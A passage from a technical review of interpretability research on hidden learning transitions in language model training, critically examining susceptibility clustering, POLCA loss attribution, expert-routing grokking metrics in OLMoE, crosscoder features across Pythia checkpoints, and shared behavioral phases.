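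The clusters often reflect what a token does rather than which token it is. An asterisk for multiplication falls into a different cluster from an asterisk for italics. Several variable names that follow a multiplication sign share a cluster. Other clusters contain opening brackets in multiple-choice questions, months and seasons, or the parts of an HTML tag. A language model labeled the clusters, and the researchers reviewed the labels. In most of 30 randomly sampled clusters, a single theme described more than 90% of the examples.

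As an outside check, Gordon and colleagues compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to break a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. They found a matching feature for 259 of the 510 clusters, or 50.8%. A perfect match was unlikely because the features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, and each token could belong to only one cluster but activate several features. The result supports about half the clusters and is inconclusive about the rest.

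When Gordon and colleagues recomputed the susceptibilities in each larger model, up to 1.4 billion parameters, tokens from the same Pythia-14M cluster were still closer together than tokens from random groups. But when they searched the larger models for new clusters, they found only 241 to 358, though larger models presumably haven't learned fewer patterns. They suggest that sampling becomes harder with more weights, distances become noisier, and responses to many patterns blur together. The number of clusters is therefore a poor estimate of the number of skills, and this finer measure may itself miss more as models grow.

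Rare patterns remain a problem too. In the one-weight example, suppose that only a share $p$ of tokens depends on the weight, so that $m=pa$. The susceptibility of those tokens is then

$$\chi=-\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,a^2s^4,$$

which is nearly proportional to $p$ when $p$ is small and the pull towards the trained weights fixes $s$. The token's own loss is not diluted, but the other quantity in the covariance is the average loss, so the dilution returns. The search also ignored groups of fewer than 20 tokens, about one in 39,000 of the sample.

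Gordon and colleagues analysed finished models, so their clusters don't show when each pattern emerged. Their theory predicts that a network's response to a pattern is near zero until the network develops structure for it. Tracking the clusters during training could therefore produce the long list of transitions needed to calculate a miss rate, if the responses grow quickly enough to count as transitions.

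### Which findings hold up

The table lists what each finding depended on. Every method involved prior choices, but they required different amounts of knowledge. The one-layer model and the code dataset came from specific hypotheses, while the researchers found the spacing fin in a general map of the network.

| Finding | Choices made beforehand | Independent support | Whole-model LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
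| Types of attention head | Heads as components; number of clusters | Ablation and attention patterns | One curve for all types |
| Separate timing of two induction heads | Those two heads; code as the dataset | In-context learning with one head ablated | One shared rise |
| Multigram circuit | One-layer model's predictions as data; bracket sentences | Ablation, path patching and composition scores | No boundary of its own |
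| Spacing fin | Heads as components; categories of token | Other seeds and retraining | No boundary of its own |
| 510 clusters in Pythia-14M | Heads as components; clustering settings | Matching features for about half | No comparison over training |

These findings allow a tentative estimate of the miss rate for the small network. Researchers have identified at least eight changes: bigrams, common n-grams, the use of position, previous-token heads, two induction heads, the multigram circuit and the spacing fin. The whole-model curve has four stages with identified content, so at most four of the eight changes can have a separate mark on it, and the miss rate is at least 50%.

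That figure depends heavily on how the changes are counted. If n-grams and position count as one change and the two induction heads as another, two of six are missing, or 33%. If the multigram circuit and the fin are too gradual to count as transitions, none of the remaining four is missing. But Hoogland and colleagues found those four by searching within the LLC stages, so it means little that none of them is missing. The list of eight also includes only changes that a few kinds of measurement have revealed so far.

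### The cost of looking more closely

With the settings above, sampling 16 heads one at a time takes 12,800 steps per checkpoint and dataset, compared with 4,000 for the 20-chain estimate of the whole network. If each step takes the same GPU time and the checkpoints are the same, the 200 GPU-hours for the whole network would become about 640 for one dataset and 1,920 for all three (real text, code and the one-layer model's predictions). Ablation needs no sampling, so it takes much less compute when researchers only want to know which heads matter at a given checkpoint.

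Susceptibilities take a lot of compute for larger models too. Gordon and colleagues used 16 GPUs at a time for Pythia-14M and 40 for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, with runs of up to five days. A five-day run on 40 GPUs uses 4,800 GPU-hours for a single checkpoint, so 100 checkpoints would take 480,000.

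## Loss split by example and by direction in weight space

Attention heads are convenient to measure, but a skill may depend on small weight changes in many heads at once. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, instead divide the network by direction in weight space. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to all the weights, such as raising one weight by 3 for every 2 that another falls. Their method, Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation (POLCA), estimates how much of the change in each example's loss comes from movement along a given direction. They designed it for polygenic tokens, whose loss curves mix the effects of several skills.

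### How POLCA works

The researchers first choose the directions using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Its top eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss has the greatest curvature. At each of a series of checkpoints, they find the top eigenvector at right angles to all the directions already chosen and add it to the list.

They then calculate how movement along each direction affected each example. If $b$ is a direction of length 1 and $\Delta_b=\langle b,\,w_{t+1}-w_t\rangle$ is how far the weights moved along it between two checkpoints, the change in the loss $\ell_x$ on example $x$ is approximately

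$$\mathrm{POLCA}_t(x,b)=\langle b,\nabla\ell_x(w_t)\rangle\,\Delta_b+\tfrac12\,c_x\,\Delta_b^2,$$

where $c_x$ is the curvature of the example's loss along $b$. If the slope is −0.5, the movement 0.2 and the curvature 1, the result is −0.1 + 0.02 = −0.08. Exact curvatures for every example would take too much compute, so the researchers estimate them from the curvature of the average loss.

The sum of these changes since the start of training is the projected loss of that example along that direction. It starts at zero and falls when movement along the direction lowers the loss on the example.

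Some directions of high curvature reflect back-and-forth movement rather than learning. The researchers therefore discard any direction along which the mean projected loss rises over training. For each remaining direction, they remove the tokens whose projected loss rises. They then group the loss curves of the remaining tokens by shape with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that leaves outliers unassigned. Because they cluster each direction separately, one token can belong to several groups.

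### A test with carried digits

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on arithmetic, where they could label the relevant skills in advance. They trained a three-layer transformer with about 9 million weights to add two three-digit numbers. They labeled each digit of the answer by its position and whether it receives a carried 1. In 347 + 285 = 632, for example, the tens and hundreds digits both receive a carried 1. They trained the model for 10,000 steps, with a new direction every 200 steps, and followed 5,000 answer digits. A workshop version, *Loss in the Crowd* (2024), covers only this test.

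Clustering the ordinary loss curves of individual digits produced two groups. These largely reflected the digits' positions, because the network learns the positions at different times, but neither group isolated carrying. The table compares this with other ways of splitting the loss. Homogeneity is the largest share of carries in any one cluster, and recall is the share of all carries in that cluster, excluding outliers. The comparison focuses on carries into the tens and hundreds, since a carry into the thousands only determines whether the first digit is 0 or 1.

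| Curves that the researchers clustered | Best carry homogeneity | Recall of that cluster | Share of clusters with a "hidden breakthrough" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0 |
| Change in exact loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Per-weight attribution | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.019 |
| Squared slope along Hessian directions | 0.664 | 0.947 | 0.284 |
| POLCA without the curvature term | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.307 |
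| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.355 |
| POLCA with checkpoints in shuffled order | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.304 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.031 |

The exact-loss result is close to chance. With random digits, 45% of tens digits and 49.5% of hundreds digits receive a carry, compared with 51.4% of the digits in the best exact-loss cluster. In POLCA's best cluster, 97.3% do, even though the algorithm had no access to the labels.

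However, the comparison gives POLCA several advantages. The per-weight method, Loss Change Allocation, used only the 50 weights with the largest final magnitudes, out of about 9.5 million. The researchers chose the clustering settings and type of basis that worked best on this arithmetic task. POLCA's best cluster also came from a search over up to 50 directions, while clustering by exact loss produced only two clusters.

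### Why carries are easy to separate

Random directions reach a homogeneity of 0.902, although each has almost no role in learning, and the network can't have learned to carry by moving along one of them. If they were drawn from the whole weight space, each would account on average for about one 9.5-millionth of the total loss change, ignoring curvature.

A likely explanation is that the same weight change has opposite effects on the loss for carry and no-carry digits. In the example above, the tens column is 4 + 8, so the answer digit is 2 without a carry and 3 with one. Before the network can tell whether there is a carry, its best guess is a probability of about one half for each of the two digits. A weight change that shifts probability toward the higher of the two possible digits lowers the loss when there is a carry and raises it when there isn't. POLCA then removes the tokens whose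 projected loss rises, which leaves mostly carries. A slight bias toward higher digits could therefore produce a nearly pure cluster of carries, even in a network that can't yet tell when to carry.

When the network learns to carry, the loss on both kinds of digit should fall from about 0.69 towards zero, because the network needs the same calculation to rule out a carry as to detect one. This fits the exact loss curves, which are hard to tell apart for the two kinds. High homogeneity therefore shows that POLCA can separate two kinds of answer, but not that it has found the moment when the network learned to carry.

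### What counts as a hidden breakthrough

The last column of the table depends on how the researchers date a breakthrough. For each curve $f$, they take the step with the greatest acceleration,

$$\arg\max_t\;\big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big]-\big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big],$$

with $\Delta=100$ steps. A cluster has a hidden breakthrough if the average date over its tokens is later than step 1,000, where the mean exact loss levels off.

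Every curve has a point of greatest acceleration, and the definition sets no minimum size or speed for the change. A cluster of flat curves with random noise would count, because its breakthrough dates would be spread over the whole run and average about step 5,000. A cluster in which half the tokens have their breakthrough at step 200 and the other half at step 2,200 would also count, because the average is 1,200. The figure of 0.355 therefore doesn't measure the share of clusters with verified transitions. For the squared slope, which isn't a loss, 28.4% of clusters also meet the definition.

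The choice of threshold nearly guarantees the zero for exact loss. The average loss has flattened by step 1,000, so most exact loss curves bend most sharply before then. If a token's loss had a large early drop and a smaller one at step 3,000, the formula would record only one, most likely the first.

The printed formula also has a sign problem. On a falling curve, the greatest positive acceleration comes when the drop slows down, not when it begins. For the logistic drops used earlier, that is about $1.3s$ after the midpoint instead of $1.3s$ before it. Unless the calculation first reverses the sign of the loss, a drop that started before step 1,000 could count as hidden because it ended after that step.

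The paper's closest thing to a null comparison is its test with random directions, in which only 3.1% of clusters meet the definition. This is good evidence that the definition doesn't produce a high share for every set of directions. However, about 45 of the 50 Hessian directions come from checkpoints after step 1,000, and the researchers chose them for their high curvature at those checkpoints. Such directions may be more likely to show late changes, whether or not the network is learning a new skill. Shuffling the order of the checkpoints doesn't test this, because the set still includes the same late checkpoints.

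Small differences between the shares may also mean little. Adding the curvature term changes the share from 0.307 to 0.355, yet Kangaslahti and colleagues describe the curves with and without the term as very similar.

The 0.355 also cannot serve as a miss rate, because a miss rate requires a count of separate transitions. At least three POLCA clusters have a carry homogeneity above 0.9, so the cluster count can include the same skill several times.

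### Whether a direction is a skill

POLCA assumes that the network acquires a skill by moving along one direction in weight space. Even if that is true, the chosen directions must match the skills, or the method can show changes that never happened.

Suppose that movement along one axis of a plane builds skill A and movement along the other builds skill B, but the researchers use the two diagonals as their basis. A token needs only skill A, so its loss has a slope of −2 along the first axis and 0 along the second. The network now learns skill B by moving a distance of 1 along the second axis. The token's loss doesn't change, but its projected losses along the diagonals change by

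$$(-\sqrt2)\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)=-1\qquad\text{and}\qquad(-\sqrt2)\left(-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\right)=+1.$$

If skill B develops suddenly, the token's projected loss drops suddenly along one diagonal and rises suddenly along the other. The token would appear to have a hidden breakthrough in a skill it doesn't use. The filter can make this worse, because it removes tokens from directions along which their projected loss rises over training. It may keep the false drop and discard the rise that cancels it.

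Kangaslahti and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They say Hessian eigenvectors may mix many concepts, directions that aren't at right angles might separate them better, and the ideal basis is an open question. They defend using linear directions by citing evidence that the loss usually has no barrier on the line between two late checkpoints with similar mechanisms. This is a reason to expect linear directions to be meaningful, but it doesn't identify which ones correspond to skills.

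The filter removed about half of the tokens in each direction, an average of 2,361 of 5,000 in the arithmetic test. The researchers conclude that any given direction is irrelevant to many examples. But if the projected losses of irrelevant tokens rise and fall equally often, about half of those tokens pass the filter. Most of the remaining tokens could then be irrelevant too, although HDBSCAN may discard some as outliers.

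A more direct test would be to undo a trained network's movement along the supposed carrying direction and check whether it fails on sums that require carrying but still solves the others. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) describes a similar test on internal features instead of weight directions. It reports that features representing intermediate steps of a calculation were present before the task loss had fallen at all. Ablating individual features then showed that the networks needed them to perform the task. This is stronger evidence of hidden learning than a cluster of similar curves, though it doesn't by itself show that the features emerged abruptly.

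### Grammar in a Wikipedia model

The second POLCA test uses a three-layer transformer with 40 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. The researchers followed 12,600 tokens at intervals of 200 steps and started with 30 directions. (They report adding one direction every 750 steps, which would give only about 19 in a run of this length, so the published settings are inconsistent.)

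The researchers dropped four of the 30 directions because the mean projected loss rose along them. Twenty-two of the remaining 26 had at least one cluster with a simple label. To label a cluster, the researchers looked at the parts of speech of each token and the three tokens before it. A label counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of the cluster at one of these four positions. They then refined the labels by hand, using the examples closest to the centre of each cluster.

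Along one direction, a cluster contains words such as "from" that follow the first clause of a sentence. The cluster's projected loss appears to drop suddenly, while its exact loss falls smoothly. Another direction separates appositives, which rename the noun before them (as in "my sister, a doctor"), from other phrases that follow a comma, such as list items. The two groups' projected losses move in opposite directions at the same times. The decreases are generally larger than the increases, but the filter would produce some of that difference because it removes tokens with a net rise in loss.

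Opposite movements could mean that the two constructions compete, so the network briefly gets worse at one while it improves at the other. They could also occur because the directions don't align with the skills, as in the example with the diagonals. The exact losses can't show which explanation is right, because the effects of competition between skills could also cancel out in them.

The 22 labelled directions don't correspond to 22 separate skills. Kangaslahti and colleagues show six directions as examples. Three have a cluster of repeated line breaks, and two others have a cluster of padding, the filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length. The researchers don't report how often random groups of tokens would get a simple label, or what share of the English clusters had hidden breakthroughs.

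Still, POLCA found more varied groups than clustering the exact loss curves did. The exact curves produced only two groups, one of padding and one of tokens that continue a noun, and showed no breakthroughs except very early in training. The part-of-speech labels may also not capture everything POLCA found, because language models learn many things that parts of speech can't describe. The researchers expect some directions without a simple label to contain meaningful clusters too.

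### Larger models and later work

Kangaslahti and colleagues say POLCA is hard to apply to larger models because of the resources needed to compute the Hessian directions and the number of checkpoints required. In the arithmetic test, 5,000 tokens, 50 directions and a reading every 20 steps give 125 million values. Storing 50 directions for a model with 7 billion weights would take about 1.4 terabytes at 32 bits per number. With fewer checkpoints, the weights move further between readings, so the approximation gets worse and it is harder to tell when short transitions happened.

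The researchers suggest that a basis that requires less compute might work nearly as well, since random directions still gave fairly pure carry clusters. But they also point out that random directions found few late breakthroughs. Such a basis might therefore preserve the clusters but miss those breakthroughs.

Rare skills would be hard to find even with unlimited computing power for calculating the directions. The English test required each cluster to contain at least 300 tokens, so finding a skill that appears in one token in 10,000 would have required following about 3 million tokens instead of 12,600. The directions also come from the Hessian of the average loss, and averaging dilutes rare skills here as it does in finite LLC estimates.

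*What do Language Models Learn and When?* cites this work for the claim that models acquire skills at sudden transition points while the loss falls smoothly, which is more than the two POLCA tests support. The citing paper's own experiments indicate that skills emerge in a similar order in different models, although the absolute times vary. Running POLCA on networks trained from several random seeds would show whether hidden breakthroughs are equally consistent.

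The largest related study from 2026, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, splits the loss by token but not by direction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) did more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights and up to 300 billion training tokens. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each validation token's loss and used the curve's midpoint as the token's learning time. In the examples they show from three runs with different seeds, the same token's loss fell at similar times, which suggests that the timing depends more on the data than on chance.

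They then replaced every token's individual drop with the average drop, keeping only the learning times. This closely reproduced the slope of the whole-model loss. The slope therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the model is learning at a given time, but not which ones. As a practical test, they gave more weight to texts with many tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. The validation loss of a 290-million-weight model then fell 11% faster than with the original data.

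This is evidence that the learning times are informative, but it doesn't prove that most tokens have a sudden transition. An S-shaped fit assigns a midpoint even to a gradual decline, and aligning curves by their fitted midpoints can make them look more alike than they are. The researchers say they use the curve to find the main learning event in noisy data, not to claim that learning follows that exact shape. With one fit per token, they also can't separate the skills behind a polygenic token. Minniti and colleagues raise the same difficulty for whole tasks, where a single sharp transition may come from one reusable computation or from several learned together.

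## Data groups and internal features in the checkpoints of open models

Wang, Yang and colleagues sorted tokens by when a model learned them. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) sorted training texts and test questions in much the same way to find out whether grokking also happens in ordinary pretraining, where a model sees most texts only once. They used 10 evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open mixture-of-experts language model with 7 billion weights. Each layer has many MLPs, called experts, instead of one, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

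### Late generalization in OLMoE

The researchers chose four domains: mathematics, code, commonsense and organic chemistry. For each domain, they report using 10,000 samples from OLMoE's training data and 10,000 test items. A training sample counts as memorized from the first checkpoint at which its loss is below a threshold and stays within 0.05 of its final value. They set each domain's threshold so that 20–25% of the samples counted as memorized before the last checkpoint. "Memorized" is a loose term here, because a model can predict a text accurately before training on it.

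Before testing a checkpoint, Li and colleagues lightly fine-tuned it to follow instructions. They also removed the 10% of test items that the model seemed most likely to have seen in training. They counted a test item as generalized from the checkpoint after which the model kept answering it correctly, allowing at most one later error.

They then grouped the training samples by memorization date and the test items by generalization date, and paired the groups. A separate model turned every text into a vector, and a matching algorithm found the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. For example, a group of mathematical texts that the model memorized at one checkpoint might be paired with the questions that most resemble them, regardless of when the model learned to answer those questions.

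In the four pairs of mathematics training and test groups that Li and colleagues plot, the training loss flattened before test accuracy rose. The delay was longer for groups that the model memorized later. Scores in mathematics and code began to rise steadily only after the model had memorized many more samples than it needed in the other two domains. Li and colleagues call this delayed generalization local grokking, because each group goes through it at its own time, and conclude that the training loss can't be used to monitor generalization.

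The flat loss is weaker evidence than it looks, because a sample enters a group only if its loss stays flat after memorization. The length of the delay also depends on the threshold, because raising it can only move the memorization date earlier, which lengthens the delay. In the original grokking experiments, the training and test examples came from the same task. Here, the comparison is between loss on web text and answers to benchmark questions, so some of the delay may occur only because the questions are harder.

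### Steps that sorting creates

Grouping items by when a model's answers to them change can produce sharp steps in accuracy even if the model hasn't improved. Suppose a model answers 10,000 yes-or-no questions at each of ten checkpoints and guesses at random every time. About one question in 32 will happen to be answered wrong at checkpoint 6 and right at checkpoints 7 to 10. If researchers collect these questions and plot their average accuracy, they will see a jump from 0% to 100% at checkpoint 7.

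| Questions plotted | Number | Checkpoints 1–3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct from checkpoint 5 | About 80 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always correct from checkpoint 7 | About 310 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| All questions | 10,000 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Either group, with new answers | As above | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row shows how to check for this. Researchers can keep the groups, reword the questions, ask every checkpoint again, and plot only the new answers. Only steps that came from learning remain. Li and colleagues used the same answers for sorting and plotting. They also had a single training run, so they couldn't compare dates across random seeds the way Wang, Yang and colleagues did for tokens.

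OLMoE was not guessing throughout, and its benchmark scores rose even without sorting the questions. But sorting them by their last wrong answer makes gradual learning look like sudden jumps. Even if the chance of a correct answer rises evenly from 20% to 80% over the ten checkpoints, questions last answered wrong at the same checkpoint appear to jump together. Having only ten checkpoints makes this worse, because short runs of correct answers can happen by chance. With 100 checkpoints, a model that guessed would almost never give 40 correct answers in a row.

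Chance can also produce the delays. Li and colleagues focused on groups that the model memorized early, because these leave more checkpoints to study afterwards. If the training groups come from the first four checkpoints and each test group is equally likely to be dated to any of the ten, the test group comes later than the training group 75% of the time.

Pure chance doesn't explain everything, however. It would produce shorter delays for groups that the model memorized later, because fewer checkpoints remain, but Li and colleagues found longer ones. Still, the trend comes from only four pairs, and four unrelated delays would be in rising order by chance one time in 24.

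### Expert routes as a measure of progress

Li and colleagues then looked for a change inside the network that might accompany the late improvement. They tracked each text's route, which is the sequence of experts that the routers select for it from the first layer to the last.

Their first metric compares the routes of different texts. In each layer, they keep the experts with the highest average routing weights, stopping once these account for 70% of the total. The distance between two routes is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other. If each expert counts as one symbol, the distance between the routes 3-1-5 and 3-5 is 1.

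The second metric, consistency, follows a single text from layer to layer. Each expert has a vector in the router's weights, and averaging these vectors by how much the text uses each expert gives one vector per layer. Consistency depends on the cosine similarity between the vectors of neighbouring layers. (The printed formula gets smaller as routes become smoother, but the published correlations with accuracy are positive, so the researchers presumably reversed the sign.)

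Route distances were low at first, when OLMoE sent nearly all texts the same way. They rose as it memorized individual texts, then fell again. A low distance can therefore mean either a barely trained model or a well-trained one. The fall was steepest in the early layers, while distances in the last layer increased.

Two controls suggest that similar texts really come to share routes. Distances between mathematical texts and code showed no downward trend, so the fall in distance between similar texts doesn't come from a change that affects all data alike. Differences in how evenly the model used its experts explained only about 6% of the variation in distance.

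The table gives the correlation of each metric with test accuracy across checkpoints. A useful loss measure should have a strong negative correlation.

| Domain | Route distance | Route consistency | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | −0.95 | 0.92 | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Code | −0.93 | 0.98 | −0.07 | 0.55 |
| Commonsense | −0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | −0.58 |
| Organic chemistry | −0.93 | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.33 |

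The route metrics do far better than the losses, but the comparison uses very few checkpoints. Li and colleagues included only checkpoints from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise, and their rank correlations suggest that this left about four to six per domain. For example, the correlation for mathematics is 0.9487, which is the value for four checkpoints whose order matches except for one tie.

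With so few points, almost any two quantities that keep rising will correlate strongly. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 4, 9, 16 have a correlation of 0.98. The number of training steps might correlate with the scores as strongly as the route metrics do, but the comparison doesn't include it. The correlations show that routes keep changing while scores improve, but they can't show that a change in routes comes first, because the analysis starts after the rise has begun.

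The researchers found similar correlations, with absolute values of at least 0.81 on four commonsense benchmarks, in a 55-million-weight model they trained themselves. They also proved a bound that links simpler routing to better generalization. The proof assumes one layer and a router that never changes, so it doesn't describe the changes they observed.

Li and colleagues propose the metrics as a way to monitor generalization during training with almost no extra computation. However, they define a memorized sample as one whose loss is close to its value at the final checkpoint, which isn't known until training ends. Live monitoring would therefore need a different rule for choosing the samples.

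### One dictionary for all checkpoints

Researchers can follow features instead of grouping texts. Features are directions in a network's internal activity that often correspond to a recognizable pattern. A sparse autoencoder finds the features in one checkpoint, but the entries in lists from separate checkpoints don't correspond to each other. A crosscoder solves this by learning one shared list, called a dictionary, for many checkpoints at once.

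Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on the middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 published checkpoints. For each token $x$, the crosscoder reads the activity $a^\theta(x)$ at every checkpoint $\theta$ and computes one shared set of feature strengths $f_i(x)$. It then reconstructs the activity at each checkpoint as

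$$\hat a^{\theta}(x)=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i^{\theta}+b^{\theta},$$

where $d_i^\theta$ is the direction of feature $i$ at that checkpoint and $b^\theta$ is a constant. Training penalizes the use of many features at once, so $d_i^\theta$ shrinks to almost nothing at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help. Its length therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present.

The largest dictionary for Pythia-160M has 98,304 features, and the one for Pythia-6.9B has 32,768. Most features follow one of two patterns. Some exist in the random initial network, drop suddenly and recover around step 128, then fade. Others begin to form around step 1,000 and peak at various later times. Most features also change direction sharply around step 1,000, so their directions before and after are nearly at right angles.

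Ge and colleagues measured how long each feature took to peak after it first appeared, to see whether features emerge abruptly enough to be the units of phase transitions. The times varied widely, and the researchers conclude that some features form gradually and others abruptly.

After step 47,000, however, the checkpoints that Ge and colleagues used are about 14,000 steps apart, so a late feature that seems to appear at once may have taken 100 steps to form, or 14,000. The spacing also affects their finding that most features last for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Eleven of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, so a feature that appears at step 1,000 and never fades is present at 21 of the 32, or 66%, although it lasts for over 99% of the training run.

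Some of the timing agrees with results from smaller networks. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token arose around steps 1,000 to 5,000, and induction features mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. A language model rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features, and more complex ones tended to peak later. The correlation was 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in when features peak.

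### Changes in the output weights

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, applied the same idea to weights instead of activity. They studied the readout, the matrix that converts a network's final internal state into a score for every possible next token. If $h$ is that state and $w$ is the row of the matrix for one token, the score is $h\cdot w$, and between two checkpoints it changes by

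$$\Delta h\cdot w+h\cdot\Delta w+\Delta h\cdot\Delta w.$$

A model can thus start giving correct answers because its internal state has improved, because its readout has improved, or because both have.

He and colleagues fitted dictionaries of 24,576 features to Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, and of 32,768 features to Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, with 32 checkpoints for each model. To find when the readout changed most, they combined six measures of change, such as how far the features' directions rotate, into a score that is high only when several rise together. In all three Pythia models, the score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600, roughly 0.4% to 1.1% through training. Of 21 dictionaries with different settings, 20 gave the same window.

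The researchers tested the windows against chance by shifting each of the six measures in time independently. The peaks in the Pythia models were higher than expected by chance ($p=0.005$ for the two smaller models and 0.04 for the largest). OLMo-2-7B scored highest between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but that peak was not clearly different from chance ($p=0.12$). The evidence for a single early reorganization therefore comes from one family of models, all trained on the same data in the same order.

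He and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read information from the model's internal state. By step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a probe could tell almost perfectly whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, while the model's own choice between forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. A date based on a model's answers can therefore be later than when the information became available inside it.

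To test whether the readout itself contributes to such delays, the researchers trained 31-million-weight networks with different learning rates for the readout. At four times the normal rate, the median readout feature peaked at step 32 instead of 64, and the gap between probe and output was smaller early in training. At a quarter of the normal rate, the median peak came at step 128. Final losses differed by no more than 0.06 nats. Each setting had only one run, but the result directly shows that developers can change when a behaviour shifts without much effect on the final loss.

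### Why a new feature is not a transition

Researchers choose the size of a dictionary before training it, so the 98,304 features aren't a count of what the network learned. Ge and colleagues also found a few cases in which several features represented nearly the same concept. And if most features turn together around step 1,000, they may all belong to one reorganization. So we can't treat the features as a list of separate transitions and count how many show up in the loss curve.

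The settings affect the timing as well. He and colleagues sorted features by whether they faded early, persisted or emerged late. The table shows the shares for three dictionaries of 8,192 features, all fitted to the same Pythia-160M checkpoints. (The two with higher penalties also used an extra training term meant to keep features from going unused.)

| Penalty for using many features | Fade early | Persist | Emerge late |
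|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 46% | Under 1% | 53% |
| 1.0 | 28% | 43% | 28% |
| 1.8 | 7% | 83% | 10% |

The share of features that fade early also depends on which checkpoints are used. It was 24% in the main dictionary for Pythia-1B, but 0.02% when He and colleagues fitted a new dictionary to the same network without the checkpoints before step 256. Their reorganization window hardly depends on these choices, so it is much better evidence of a change than any single feature's history.

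The penalty may also make gradual growth look sudden. Suppose an idealized dictionary incurs a fixed penalty $c$ for each feature it uses. Leaving out a feature of strength $s$ adds $s^2$ to the reconstruction error, so the dictionary includes the feature only if $s^2>c$. If $c=0.3$ and the strength grows evenly from 0.1 to 1.0 over ten checkpoints, the dictionary omits the feature at the first five checkpoints, then includes it at a strength of 0.6. Real crosscoders use smoother penalties, which should soften the jump but may not remove it.

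A feature's presence also does not mean that the network uses it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on checkpoints of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, models with about a billion weights each. They estimated how much removing each feature would harm the model's choice of verb form, and compared the effects across checkpoints.

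In Pythia-1B, one feature detects "man" as a word or part of a word. It had 52% of its total effect at the checkpoint after 1 billion training tokens, 1% after 4 billion and 46% after 286 billion. Another feature, for compound nouns, had essentially all its effect at the 4-billion-token checkpoint. These percentages compare a feature only with itself, so a large percentage can correspond to a tiny effect. Still, they show that a feature's role in a task can change in ways its first appearance doesn't reveal.

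Internal activity can also keep changing after behaviour has settled. In OLMo-1B, accuracy on verb agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, but the middle layer's activity kept changing until training ended at 3 trillion. Bayazit and colleagues interpret this as continued refinement. The changes could include transitions that don't show in the accuracy curve, or they could be only a slow drift that doesn't affect the task.

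To count as a structural transition, a feature would have to appear quickly compared with the rest of training, and at about the same point in training under other dictionary settings. It would also have to be part of a mechanism the network uses, which researchers can test by ablation at checkpoints before and after the feature appears. Nobody has applied all these tests to the tens of thousands of features in these dictionaries.

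### Three phases shared by many models

*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that a few broad changes account for most of what language models learn. The paper covers 1,418 model instances, counting each checkpoint of each training run separately. The models had from 14 million to 12 billion weights and used transformer, Mamba or RWKV architectures.

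At each checkpoint, the researchers recorded the log-probability that the model gave to tens of thousands of words in natural sentences. They then predicted these values from three simple quantities: how common the word is, how probable it is after the four words before it (its 5-gram probability), and how similar its meaning is to the rest of the context. Three phases appeared in every model:

- First, predictions come to depend strongly on how common a word is.
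- That dependence then weakens, and the influence of 5-gram probability grows.
- Finally, the influence of all three quantities changes more slowly and begins to stabilize.

The order was the same across models, although the timing varied. In the models that Michaelov and colleagues trained themselves, predictions from different seeds and architectures had a correlation of at least 0.93 from step 80 onward.

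The three quantities explained 86–98% of the variance in log-probability when word frequency had its greatest influence. That share then fell, most in the largest models. It was at least 50% throughout training, except in the first steps.

Even a small unexplained share of the variance can include the effects of many skills. Suppose a skill raises the log-probability by 2 nats on one word in 10,000. It adds about $0.0001\times2^2=0.0004$ to the variance across words. If we assume a total variance of 6, then 300 such skills on separate words would account for 2% of it, and 7,500 would account for half.

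The explained part could also contain many separate learning events. The 5-gram probability is a single predictor that summarizes a vast number of word sequences. If a network learned these sequences one at a time, each quite suddenly, the predictor's influence would still increase smoothly, just as many small drops produce a smooth loss curve. The shared phases are good evidence that models learn broad patterns in a common order, but they don't show whether models learn the individual patterns gradually.

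Michaelov and colleagues also tested only single-token words from the fifth position onward, in sentences with no capital letters after the first word, so their result can show little about names, code or arithmetic. They note that the fit declined most for the largest Pythia models in the last phase, when these models were already beating smaller ones on standard benchmarks. They suggest that the predictions had begun to reflect more complex cues. The abilities that developers most want to notice may therefore show up mainly in the part of the predictions that the three quantities don't explain.

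## A bracket-matching circuit followed through 154 checkpoints of Pythia-1B

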